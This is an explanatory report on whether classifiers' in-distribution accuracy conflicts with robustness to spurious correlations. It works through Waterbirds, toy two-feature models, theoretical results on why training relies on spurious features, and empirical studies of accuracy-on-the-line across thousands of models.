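# Do accuracy and robustness to spurious correlations trade off?

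## What does it mean to say that accuracy and robustness trade off?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly, and take the test examples from the same source as the training examples. The classifier is then used on data from other sources, such as another hospital, another camera or a later year. One hypothesis is that accuracy on familiar data conflicts with accuracy on unfamiliar data, because a classifier can score well on familiar data by exploiting patterns that hold only there. Whether the two conflict determines whether developers can use accuracy on familiar data to choose between models.

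### The Waterbirds example

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background indicates the right answer for 95% of the training images. The dataset is still in use, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests its method on it.

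Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups of very different sizes. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

That imbalance matters because ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every image counts equally in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of it. ERM also doesn't distinguish predictions based on the bird from predictions based on the background. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the trained model will prioritise the background if it is easier to learn than the bird.

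The made-up figures below show how a good average can hide the result. They are for two classifiers tested on 1,000 photographs, mixed in the same proportions as the training data. Classifier A relies heavily on the background, and classifier B relies on the bird.

| Group | Photographs | A: correct | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 760 | 741 (97.5%) | 684 (90%) |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 24 (60%) | 36 (90%) |
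| Waterbirds on water | 190 | 184 (97%) | 171 (90%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |

Classifier A misclassifies nine of the ten waterbirds on land and still has an average accuracy of 95%, because those nine mistakes lower the average by less than one percentage point. A rule that ignored the bird and predicted "waterbird" whenever it detected water would also get 950 photographs right, but its accuracy would be 0% in two of the four groups.

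For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 10% for A and 90% for B. (On the real dataset, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training.) Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so changing the mixture cannot push it below the worst-group accuracy, provided the photographs within each group stay the same. This guarantee would not cover a bird on snow, which belongs to none of the groups.

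### Accuracy in and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. For Waterbirds, a simple OOD test puts half of each bird type on each background. Classifier A would then score about 74% and B would still score 90%, so B is more accurate on this test even though A is more accurate ID.

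Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, write this relation down for a simpler case with one majority group and one minority group. The majority makes up 90% of the training distribution and half of the OOD test:

- ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy
- OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose a change to a model raises its majority accuracy by one point and lowers its minority accuracy. By these formulas, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls when the loss in minority accuracy is between one and nine points. With a 95/5 split, as in Waterbirds, the upper limit is nineteen points. The rarer the minority, the more minority accuracy a model can lose while its ID accuracy still rises.

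Studies that compare many models usually draw a scatter plot with one dot per model, ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. Many first apply the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, to the accuracies. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which spreads out the crowded region near 100%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that the dots fell much closer to a rising straight line on this scale.

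### What "spurious" and "robust" mean here

A core feature, such as the shape of the bird, has the same relation to the label in all the distributions under consideration. A spurious feature, such as the background, predicts the label in the training distribution but predicts it less well, or misleads, in another. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) similarly defines core features as those whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious features as those for which it differs.

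Other authors use the word differently. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal notion. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails to generalise to new data (44% of papers), followed by that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it causes social or ethical harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

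A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon drives both, but the correlation is stable and a model could safely use it to predict tides. It is spurious in the statistical sense but not in the sense this report is about, which is instability across distributions. The opposite case occurs in language data. Negation words such as "never" predict the label "contradiction" in a standard dataset of sentence pairs, largely because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences, but adding a negation to a sentence really can make it contradict another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the true label does depend on, are the more common kind in language tasks.

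The choice of definition also affects which questions remain open. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious correlations as relationships that improve ID performance and harm OOD performance. Under that definition, every spurious correlation involves some conflict, and the open question is how often such correlations occur. The definition by instability leaves open whether using the feature helps ID performance and whether it hurts OOD performance. It also covers features that predict the training label perfectly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the formal definition of Ye and colleagues for excluding that case.

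Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. Real gulls do live near water, so the background may be a reliable clue for a camera that stays on one beach. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that nearly every feature of language correlates with the label to some degree, so someone with domain knowledge has to identify which correlations threaten robustness.

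"Robustness" also needs care, because a large literature uses it to mean resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small to see, that an attacker computes to make the classifier fail. This resistance differs from robustness to spurious correlations and can even reduce it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty models trained on adversarially perturbed images. Across five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, these models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did.

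Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. The attacker can change the input only by a limited amount, and has to spread that change over more features when the model uses spurious features alongside core ones. If the limit applies only to the largest change in any one feature, the effect appears only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones. Training against attacks often lowers ordinary accuracy too, but that is a separate trade-off and is only weak evidence about this one. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy under attack added almost nothing to predictions of accuracy on natural OOD data once ID accuracy was known.

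### The hypothesis, step by step

The argument for a trade-off is that spurious features predict the label in the training distribution, so using them raises in-distribution (ID) accuracy. More accurate models would therefore use them more, and generalise worse to data where these features predict badly. Wenzel and colleagues describe this trade-off as a common assumption in research on generalisation to new domains, and report that they did not observe it.

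Using a spurious feature raises ID accuracy only if the model still makes errors with the core features as it has learned them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in linear regression, reliance on a spurious feature trades off against test loss, so some reliance can help ID performance. A model that could already identify every bird from its shape would gain no accuracy by using the background. In practice, a model may still rely on the background because shape is harder to learn.

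The step from "spurious features help" to "more accurate models use them more" is the weakest, because a model can become more accurate in other ways. Starting from classifier B, a developer can raise ID accuracy to 95% by letting the model use the background, which gives classifier A. The developer could instead improve the model's recognition of birds until it reaches 95% in every group. Both changes add five points of ID accuracy, but the first lowers worst-group accuracy to 10%, while the second raises it to 95%. Which kind of improvement real models make is an empirical question.

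Finally, relying on a spurious feature hurts accuracy on new data only if the correlation no longer holds there. If a new set of photographs still shows nearly all waterbirds on water, classifier A will do well on it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most leading OOD tests lack a shift that would expose this reliance.

### Three separate claims

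People who say that accuracy and robustness trade off may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A trade-off can mean a trend across a given collection of models, where those with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Researchers call this an inverse correlation, and it depends on which models they collected. There may also be no trend, as when models with the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy, which is known as underspecification. In that case, ID accuracy can't be used to identify the robust model, but choosing that model doesn't require giving up any ID accuracy.

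**The trade-off at the frontier.** In this sense, the trade-off is among the best models that can be trained with the available data and methods. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe it as a case where the model with the highest ID accuracy is not the one with the highest OOD accuracy. At the frontier, a developer can improve one measure only by giving up some of the other. New training methods or more data can move the frontier, so the trade-off need not be permanent.

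One version of the claim is that a model loses accuracy when developers make it stop using a spurious feature. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) measures this loss as the difference in accuracy between a "full model", trained with the feature, and a "core model", trained without it. Earlier work had attributed the loss to core features that are too noisy to determine the label alone, or to removal methods that also damage the core features. Khani and Liang show that it can occur even when neither problem is present. If removal turned classifier A into classifier B, ID accuracy would fall by five points. That would not establish a trade-off at the frontier, since some other method might produce a model that scores 95% in every group.

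ID and OOD accuracy can be positively correlated across a collection of models and still trade off at the frontier. In a hypothetical collection of 100 models, 95 lie along a rising line, from 60% ID and 45% OOD accuracy to 93% ID and 80% OOD. The other five have ID accuracies of 94, 95, 96, 97 and 98%, and OOD accuracies of 78, 75, 71, 66 and 60%, respectively. The correlation across all 100 is clearly positive, so the claim of an inverse trend is false. But the model with the highest ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy 20 points below the best. If these 100 are all the models anyone can obtain, there is a trade-off at the frontier.

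Conversely, a set of models can show an inverse trend even when the frontier has no trade-off. For example, the ten models in a study may fall on a line where higher accuracy goes with lower robustness, while an eleventh model that the study left out beats all ten on both measures.

For a developer who has to choose one model, the top end of the plot matters more than the overall slope. Wenzel and colleagues advise maximising ID accuracy as a good way to maximise OOD accuracy. In the sketch, following that advice works along most of the line, but at the top end it leads the developer to choose the model with 60%. Teney and colleagues object that a study that selects models by ID accuracy will never find the best one OOD if it differs from the best one ID. Selecting by OOD accuracy requires data from the new distribution, which developers often lack. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*,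 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) call any method for generalising to new domains incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing among the models it produces.

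## When does theory say there must be a trade-off?

Whether there is a trade-off at the frontier depends on how the features relate to the label and how that relation changes out of distribution. Even a two-feature model, small enough to solve by hand, produces rising trends and both small and large trade-offs.

### A model with two features

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1 in every distribution. The spurious feature also has mean y and variance 1 in the training distribution, but its mean is m·y out of distribution. The two features are independent given the label. At m = 1 nothing changes, at m = 0.5 the spurious signal is half as strong, at m = 0 it is gone, and at m = −1 the spurious feature predicts the wrong label as strongly as it predicted the right one in training. *Discovering Latent Groups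 for Robust Classification* (2026) uses nearly the same model, with a spurious feature that changes sign in the harder subgroup.

A linear rule gives the core feature a weight a and the spurious feature a weight b, adds them up and predicts the sign of the sum. The prediction is right when the sum has the same sign as y, which means that y times the sum is positive. In distribution, y times the sum is normal with mean a + b and variance a² + b². Out of distribution the mean is a + mb and the variance stays the same. The accuracies are therefore:

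- ID accuracy = Φ((a + b) / √(a² + b²))
- OOD accuracy = Φ((a + mb) / √(a² + b²))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and the probit transform is its inverse. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the core weight can stay at 1.

| Weights (core, spurious) | ID | OOD, m = 0.5 | OOD, m = 0 | OOD, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (1, 0.25) | 88.7% | 86.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
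| (1, 0.5) | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| (1, 1) | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| (1, 2) | 91.0% | 81.4% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The best rule weights each feature in proportion to its mean. That gives (1, 1) in distribution and (1, m) out of distribution.

At m = 0.5, going from the core feature alone to the weights (1, 0.5) raises ID accuracy by seven points and OOD accuracy by almost three. Going on to (1, 1) raises ID accuracy by about one more point but lowers OOD accuracy by slightly more than one. So in the same model, a researcher who plots the weaker rules will see OOD accuracy rise with ID accuracy, while one who compares only the best rules will see a small trade-off. Equal weights still beat the core feature alone OOD, by 85.6% to 84.1%, so removing the weakened feature would lower accuracy on both distributions.

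Weighting the two features equally gives the same OOD accuracy as using the core feature alone when (1 + m)/√2 = 1, or m ≈ 0.41. With less weight on the spurious feature, that feature can weaken further before using it does harm. The threshold falls to m ≈ 0.24 with weights (1, 0.5) and to about 0.12 with (1, 0.25). If m is positive, a small enough weight on the spurious feature improves OOD accuracy, but if m is zero or negative, any positive weight lowers it. The equal-weights rule will therefore do worse than the core-only rule only on tests whose shift takes m below 0.41.

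The trade-off is large when the correlation reverses. At m = −1, the ID-optimal rule scores only 50% on the new data, while the best OOD rule has weights (1, −1) and scores 92.1% OOD but 50% ID. A developer who doesn't know m in advance can't use that rule. If m may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, using the core feature alone gives the highest worst-case accuracy, 84.1%, but its ID accuracy is eight points below the optimum.

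The model can also produce underspecification. The weights (1, 0.5) and (1, 2) give the same ID accuracy, but at m = −1 the first gives 67.3% accuracy and the second 32.7%.

### When no classifier can be best on both

A more flexible classifier would not remove the trade-off in this example. When two classes are normally distributed with equal frequency and spread, no classifier is more accurate than the linear one that follows the difference between the class means. More training data would not help either, because the formulas already assume that the developer can find any weights exactly.

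The most accurate classifier on a distribution predicts, for each input, whichever label is more probable under that distribution. One classifier can therefore be the most accurate on two distributions only if every input that occurs in both has the same more probable label in each. In the two-feature model, the more probable label sometimes differs. For example, an input with a core value of 0.8 and a spurious value of −1 has a sum of −0.2 under the best ID rule, which predicts −1. Under the best rule for m = 0.5, the sum is +0.3 and the prediction is +1.

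The conflict therefore disappears if the input shows which distribution it came from, because a classifier can then use a different rule for each. In the model in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a rule that reverses the weight on the spurious feature does as well on the hard subgroup as the ordinary rule does on the easy one. It is difficult, though, to tell which subgroup an example belongs to.

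The conflict also disappears if the core feature completely determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the best predictor on the training distribution is then also the best on every distribution where the core feature determines the label in the same way. They give Waterbirds as an example, since a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird or a landbird.

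The kind of shift matters as much as its size. If the shift shrank the means of both features to 0.7 of their old values, instead of weakening only one, each rule's OOD accuracy would be exactly 0.7 times its ID accuracy on the probit scale. All rules would then lie on a straight line, so the rule with the best ID accuracy would also have the best OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with many features. In their model, the class means shrink by a common factor and move in a random direction, and the noise may grow by a common factor. The move has little effect on accuracy because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained without knowledge of it. Deviations from the line shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of features.

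Their theorem doesn't cover a shift that singles out a feature the classifiers use. Models can also stray from the line when the shift changes the shape of the noise. Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A straight line explained 93% of the variation in OOD accuracy across models when the added noise had the same covariance as the images, but 44% when the noise was equally strong in all directions. Theory therefore permits both a perfect rising line and a severe conflict, depending on the shift.

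### A strong core feature leaves little to gain

The spurious feature is useful in the first example because the core feature alone misclassifies 16% of inputs. If the core feature instead has mean 3y, with everything else unchanged, it scores 99.87% on its own on both distributions. The ID optimum, with weights (3, 1), scores 99.92% ID and 99.43% OOD at m = −1. Its score on the reversed data is therefore less than half a point below that of the core feature alone, compared with 34 points below when the core feature was weak.

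The conflict is still visible in the error counts. Out of 10,000 reversed examples, a classifier that uses only the core feature misclassifies about 14, while the ID optimum misclassifies about 57. This difference could matter for a medical system, but it would be hard to see on a scatter plot of accuracies.

The small loss also depends on training finding the right weights. A rule that gives the two features equal weight scores 99.77% ID, 0.15 points below the optimum, but 92.1% on the reversed data. When the core feature is strong, a rule that relies far too much on the spurious feature has almost the same ID accuracy as one that uses it sparingly.

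### Why trained models use spurious features they don't need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why ordinary training relies on spurious features even in tasks that should be easy. In the tasks they studied, the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution everywhere, the spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the two features are independent given the label. There can be no trade-off at the frontier in such tasks, because a classifier that uses only the core feature makes no errors anywhere.

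The simplest such task has four kinds of example. The core feature always equals the label y, while the spurious feature equals y for a majority of examples and −y for a minority, like birds on their usual and unusual backgrounds. If a linear classifier trains for long enough on data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent converges to the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On this task, the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature however strong the correlation is, as long as there are some minority examples. The correlation alone therefore does not explain the failure, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two further causes.

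**Geometric skew.** A model needs larger weights to fit a larger sample. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on real image data and suspect it happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples, but they did not prove this. The minority group is small, so small weights are enough to fit it. A model can then fit all the data with smaller weights overall by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature for the few remaining examples.

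As an invented example, suppose the spurious feature is +1 or −1, and it agrees with the label in a large majority group and disagrees in a small minority group. The hardest majority example has a core value of 1 in the direction of its label, and the hardest minority example has 3. A rule that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a score of at least 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) also achieve this, since the hardest majority example scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the hardest minority example scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, but this weight vector has a length of only 0.71. The max-margin solution is therefore (0.5, 0.5), although the core feature alone separates the classes perfectly. A new example with a core value of 1 and a spurious feature that points to the wrong class scores 0, which puts it on the decision boundary.

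Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the effect. Let r be the length of the core weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the data. According to the informal version of their theorem, a spurious feature with values ±1 gets a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the feature lowers an example's score from 1 to −0.2 or less. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

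They tested the prediction on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. They gave each digit a binary "background colour", varied how often it agreed with the class in training, and made it always disagree at test time. The max-margin classifier's OOD accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation grew. In a neural network experiment, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images, with the colour matching the class for half of the training images. OOD accuracy dropped by at least ten points.

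Nagarajan and colleagues also show that a spurious correlation can be invisible to people. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs regardless of label, making almost all of them bluish and about 20 out of 18,000 greenish, then tested only on greenish images. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels. This difference reproduces the picture in a bluish image but gives its negative in a greenish one, so patterns that predict the label in nearly all training images are reversed in the test images. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

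The other cause, **statistical skew**, arises because training stops after a finite time. On the four-point task, the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent approaches it very slowly. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so the first step moves the weights towards the average of each example's features multiplied by its label. If the spurious feature agrees with the label for 95% of examples, this step gives it 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times the weight of the core feature. The other 5% of examples have more influence on later steps, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls.

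With the exponential loss, a smooth penalty that behaves much like the usual one, the equations for this task can be solved exactly. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With a 95% correlation and both features equal to ±1, the spurious weight is 62% of the core weight at time 10, 24% at time 1,000 and 11% at time 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio falls at this logarithmic rate in all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and that stronger correlations slow the decline.

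To isolate the effect of statistical skew, they needed data without geometric skew. They made two copies of a set of images, one with the spurious feature aligned with the label and one with it opposed, and used both together as a control. They then duplicated the aligned images until there were ten for every opposed image. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still less robust to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the control, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

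In these easy tasks, linear models learn to rely on the spurious feature only if the training data has at least one of the two skews. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes of this reliance in harder tasks and deeper models.

The failures are real, but a model that fails this way gains nothing that a robust model must give up. For example, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature was always right, another was ten times larger but right for only 90% of examples, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% training accuracy by using the large feature for most examples and memorising the exceptions from their noise. On new examples, it scored about 90% where the large feature was right and about 30% where it was wrong. That is roughly 84% in distribution and 36% when the correlation reverses, while the feature that is always right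 gives 100% on both.

Here ordinary training produced a model that did worse on both distributions than another model with the same architecture but different weights. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of training to find max-margin solutions, which allow some examples much larger margins than others. They prove that in this task, with fewer features than examples, a linear rule with equal margins on all training examples must use only the perfect feature. In their vision and language experiments, loss functions designed to even out the margins also reduced reliance on shortcuts.

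### Regression: limited data and unstable noise

Accuracy and robustness can conflict when data is limited, even if they wouldn't with unlimited data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* studies a model in which the target depends only on core features and noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. With unlimited data, the best fit would ignore the spurious features. With limited data, developers often penalize the squared weights (a ridge penalty) because this lowers the test loss. The penalty is smaller when a weight is split between correlated features than when it is all on one, so some of the weight moves to the spurious features.

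Without the penalty, reliance on the spurious features is zero on average. The paper proves that as the penalty grows from zero, ID loss at first falls while reliance rises, and that ID loss is lowest at a penalty where reliance is positive and still rising. The proof assumes uncorrelated core features and a sample that is large relative to the number of features. A developer who tunes the penalty on ID data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious features, which raises a lower bound on its error when core and spurious features become independent. Noisy labels can also cause a trade-off. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear classifiers with many irrelevant features.

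Teney and colleagues give a toy example in which the spurious feature equals the target plus noise. Only the amount of noise changes between distributions, so the feature's correlation with the target never reverses. They prove that adding such a feature to a linear regression always lowers the ID error, and raises the OOD error if the feature is unstable enough.

Suppose the target has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25 in training. A regression on this feature alone gives it a weight of 0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for always predicting the average. If the noise variance later rises to 4, the error rises to 2.6, so the model would have done better without the feature. Teney and colleagues consider such cases obviously possible in theory, and their argument depends on whether real datasets contain them.

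### Conflicts between required invariances

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a more general account. They treat robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability as invariances, meaning requirements that a model's behaviour stay stable under certain changes. Robustness requires stability across environments, such as different hospitals. But a model can raise its accuracy on the training distribution by using any correlation that helps prediction there, including unstable ones. Trade-offs arise where these goals are incompatible.

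The two-feature model fits this description well. Accuracy is the same for every m only when the spurious weight is zero, and ID accuracy is highest only when the spurious weight equals the core weight. But the description doesn't give the size of the conflict, which was eight points of ID accuracy with the weak core feature and 0.06 with the strong one.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal knowledge can soften or resolve such trade-offs because it separates stable mechanisms from unstable correlations. For robustness, they do this partly by changing the goal from accuracy on the training distribution to accuracy under interventions. A developer who knows which feature is spurious can choose the core-only rule with confidence, but that rule still scores 84.1% rather than 92.1% on the training distribution.

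Their evidence is a simulation of 6,000 patients in three hospitals, where the task is to predict readmission. One input is a measurement artefact that depends on the hospital and has no effect on the outcome. Of the five methods compared, a model that used the true causal graph to select its inputs was the most accurate on the ordinary test set. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on additional synthetic hospitals, did best on a hospital held out from training. Both beat the non-causal methods, but a small trade-off remained between them.

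Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation used only one causal model with one set of coefficients, and that they supplied the true graph, which a real developer would have to guess or estimate. The model built from the graph also received the hospital's identity as an input, while the other methods could infer it only from the artefact.

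## Do more accurate models generalise better across datasets and architectures?

In theory, accuracy on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data can either rise together or conflict severely, so we need measurements to find out which is usual. Several research groups have tested hundreds or thousands of trained classifiers on both kinds of data. In most of these comparisons, classifiers with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, though the strength of the relation varied a great deal between datasets.

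### Image classifiers on a line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers were for ImageNet, a dataset of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most earlier work had altered the test images, for example with noise or blur, but Taori and colleagues also used unaltered images from new sources. One such set is ImageNetV2, whose makers repeated the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. Classifiers score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 because of small unintended differences between the two sets, although people do about equally well on both.

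Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracies of the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any method for improving robustness. They used a logit scale, which stretches accuracies near 100% much like the probit transform. The r², or share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes), 0.95 for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for a second set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

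Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose with accuracy on ImageNet, but the trend bent sharply. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

Miller and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets and fitted lines on the probit scale. The results below are a selection.

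| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the data collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
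| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The OOD score for the satellite dataset is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst, so it is a harder test than average accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines fell on the same line as modern neural networks. They also varied the settings of each method, stopped training at different points and trained on between 1% and 80% of the data. Every change moved models along this line, where a one-unit gain in accuracy in distribution, measured on the probit scale, came with a 0.77-unit gain on CIFAR-10.2. The models stayed on the line as accuracy rose, which suggests that the later stages of training did not mostly teach them patterns that fail on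 CIFAR-10.2.

The models on the line seem to learn some patterns peculiar to their training set. Miller and colleagues took classifiers trained only on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, restricting their answers to the CIFAR-10 classes. Their accuracies on the two datasets were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues read this as support for the view that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 itself. ID and OOD accuracy can therefore rise together even when dataset-specific patterns contribute to the gap between them.

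Miller and colleagues also reported cases where the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy did not hold. The clearest is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images, where the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but didn't remove it. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set has fewer independent examples than images.

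The other exceptions were some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, including the equal-strength noise described earlier, and a version of the wildlife dataset split differently into training and test images. None of these exceptions is an inverse correlation, and Camelyon17 is a case of underspecification.

### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a higher OOD score is weak evidence that a training method has made a model more robust. The method may only have made the model better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

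effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β is the fitted line, converted back to percentages. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

A model's effective robustness can rise even when the model gets worse. Suppose that in a task with two equally common classes, the line has a slope of 0.77 on the probit scale and passes through 50% on both axes. A model on the line with 97.7% ID accuracy has 93.8% OOD accuracy. If it instead guesses at random on half of its inputs, its accuracies fall to 73.9% ID and 71.9% OOD. The line predicts only 68.9% OOD accuracy for a model with 73.9% ID accuracy, so guessing raises the model's effective robustness by three percentage points. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing in random answers puts a model above the line in this way.

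For this reason Taori and colleagues added a measure called relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention produces in a given model. A useful intervention has to score above zero on both measures, and few did. For example, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations were on average 6.7 points above the line in a test that used the worst frame from a short stretch of video. But those built on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the same test, so ordinary training would have given higher accuracy on the difficult frames as well.

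Some reported trade-offs between accuracy and robustness depend on whether "robustness" means OOD accuracy, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, or effective robustness. A method that lowers ID accuracy by ten points and OOD accuracy by five narrows the gap and may well raise effective robustness, but its user is worse off on both kinds of data. The hypothesis here is about OOD accuracy.

Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied datasets raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and that it did so inconsistently. Shrinking the ImageNet training set lowered accuracy but left the models on the same linear trend between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift.

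### Why the dots form a line

Miller and colleagues' theorem gives one explanation, for normally distributed data and linear classifiers. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives another, which does not assume a particular data distribution but requires two conditions.

One condition is that stronger models correctly classify nearly every example that weaker models do. If a 70% model and an 80% model made their mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14% of examples (0.7 × 0.2). Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet models and found that this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

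Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The middle model then gets right an extra 10% of the examples, and the best model another 10%. On new data, the gaps in accuracy between successive models equal the shares that these two groups of examples now make up. If both shares fall to 8%, plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gives a straight line with a slope of 0.8. If the middle model's extra share grows to 40% and the best model's falls to zero, the OOD accuracies might be 50, 90 and 90%, which is far from a line.

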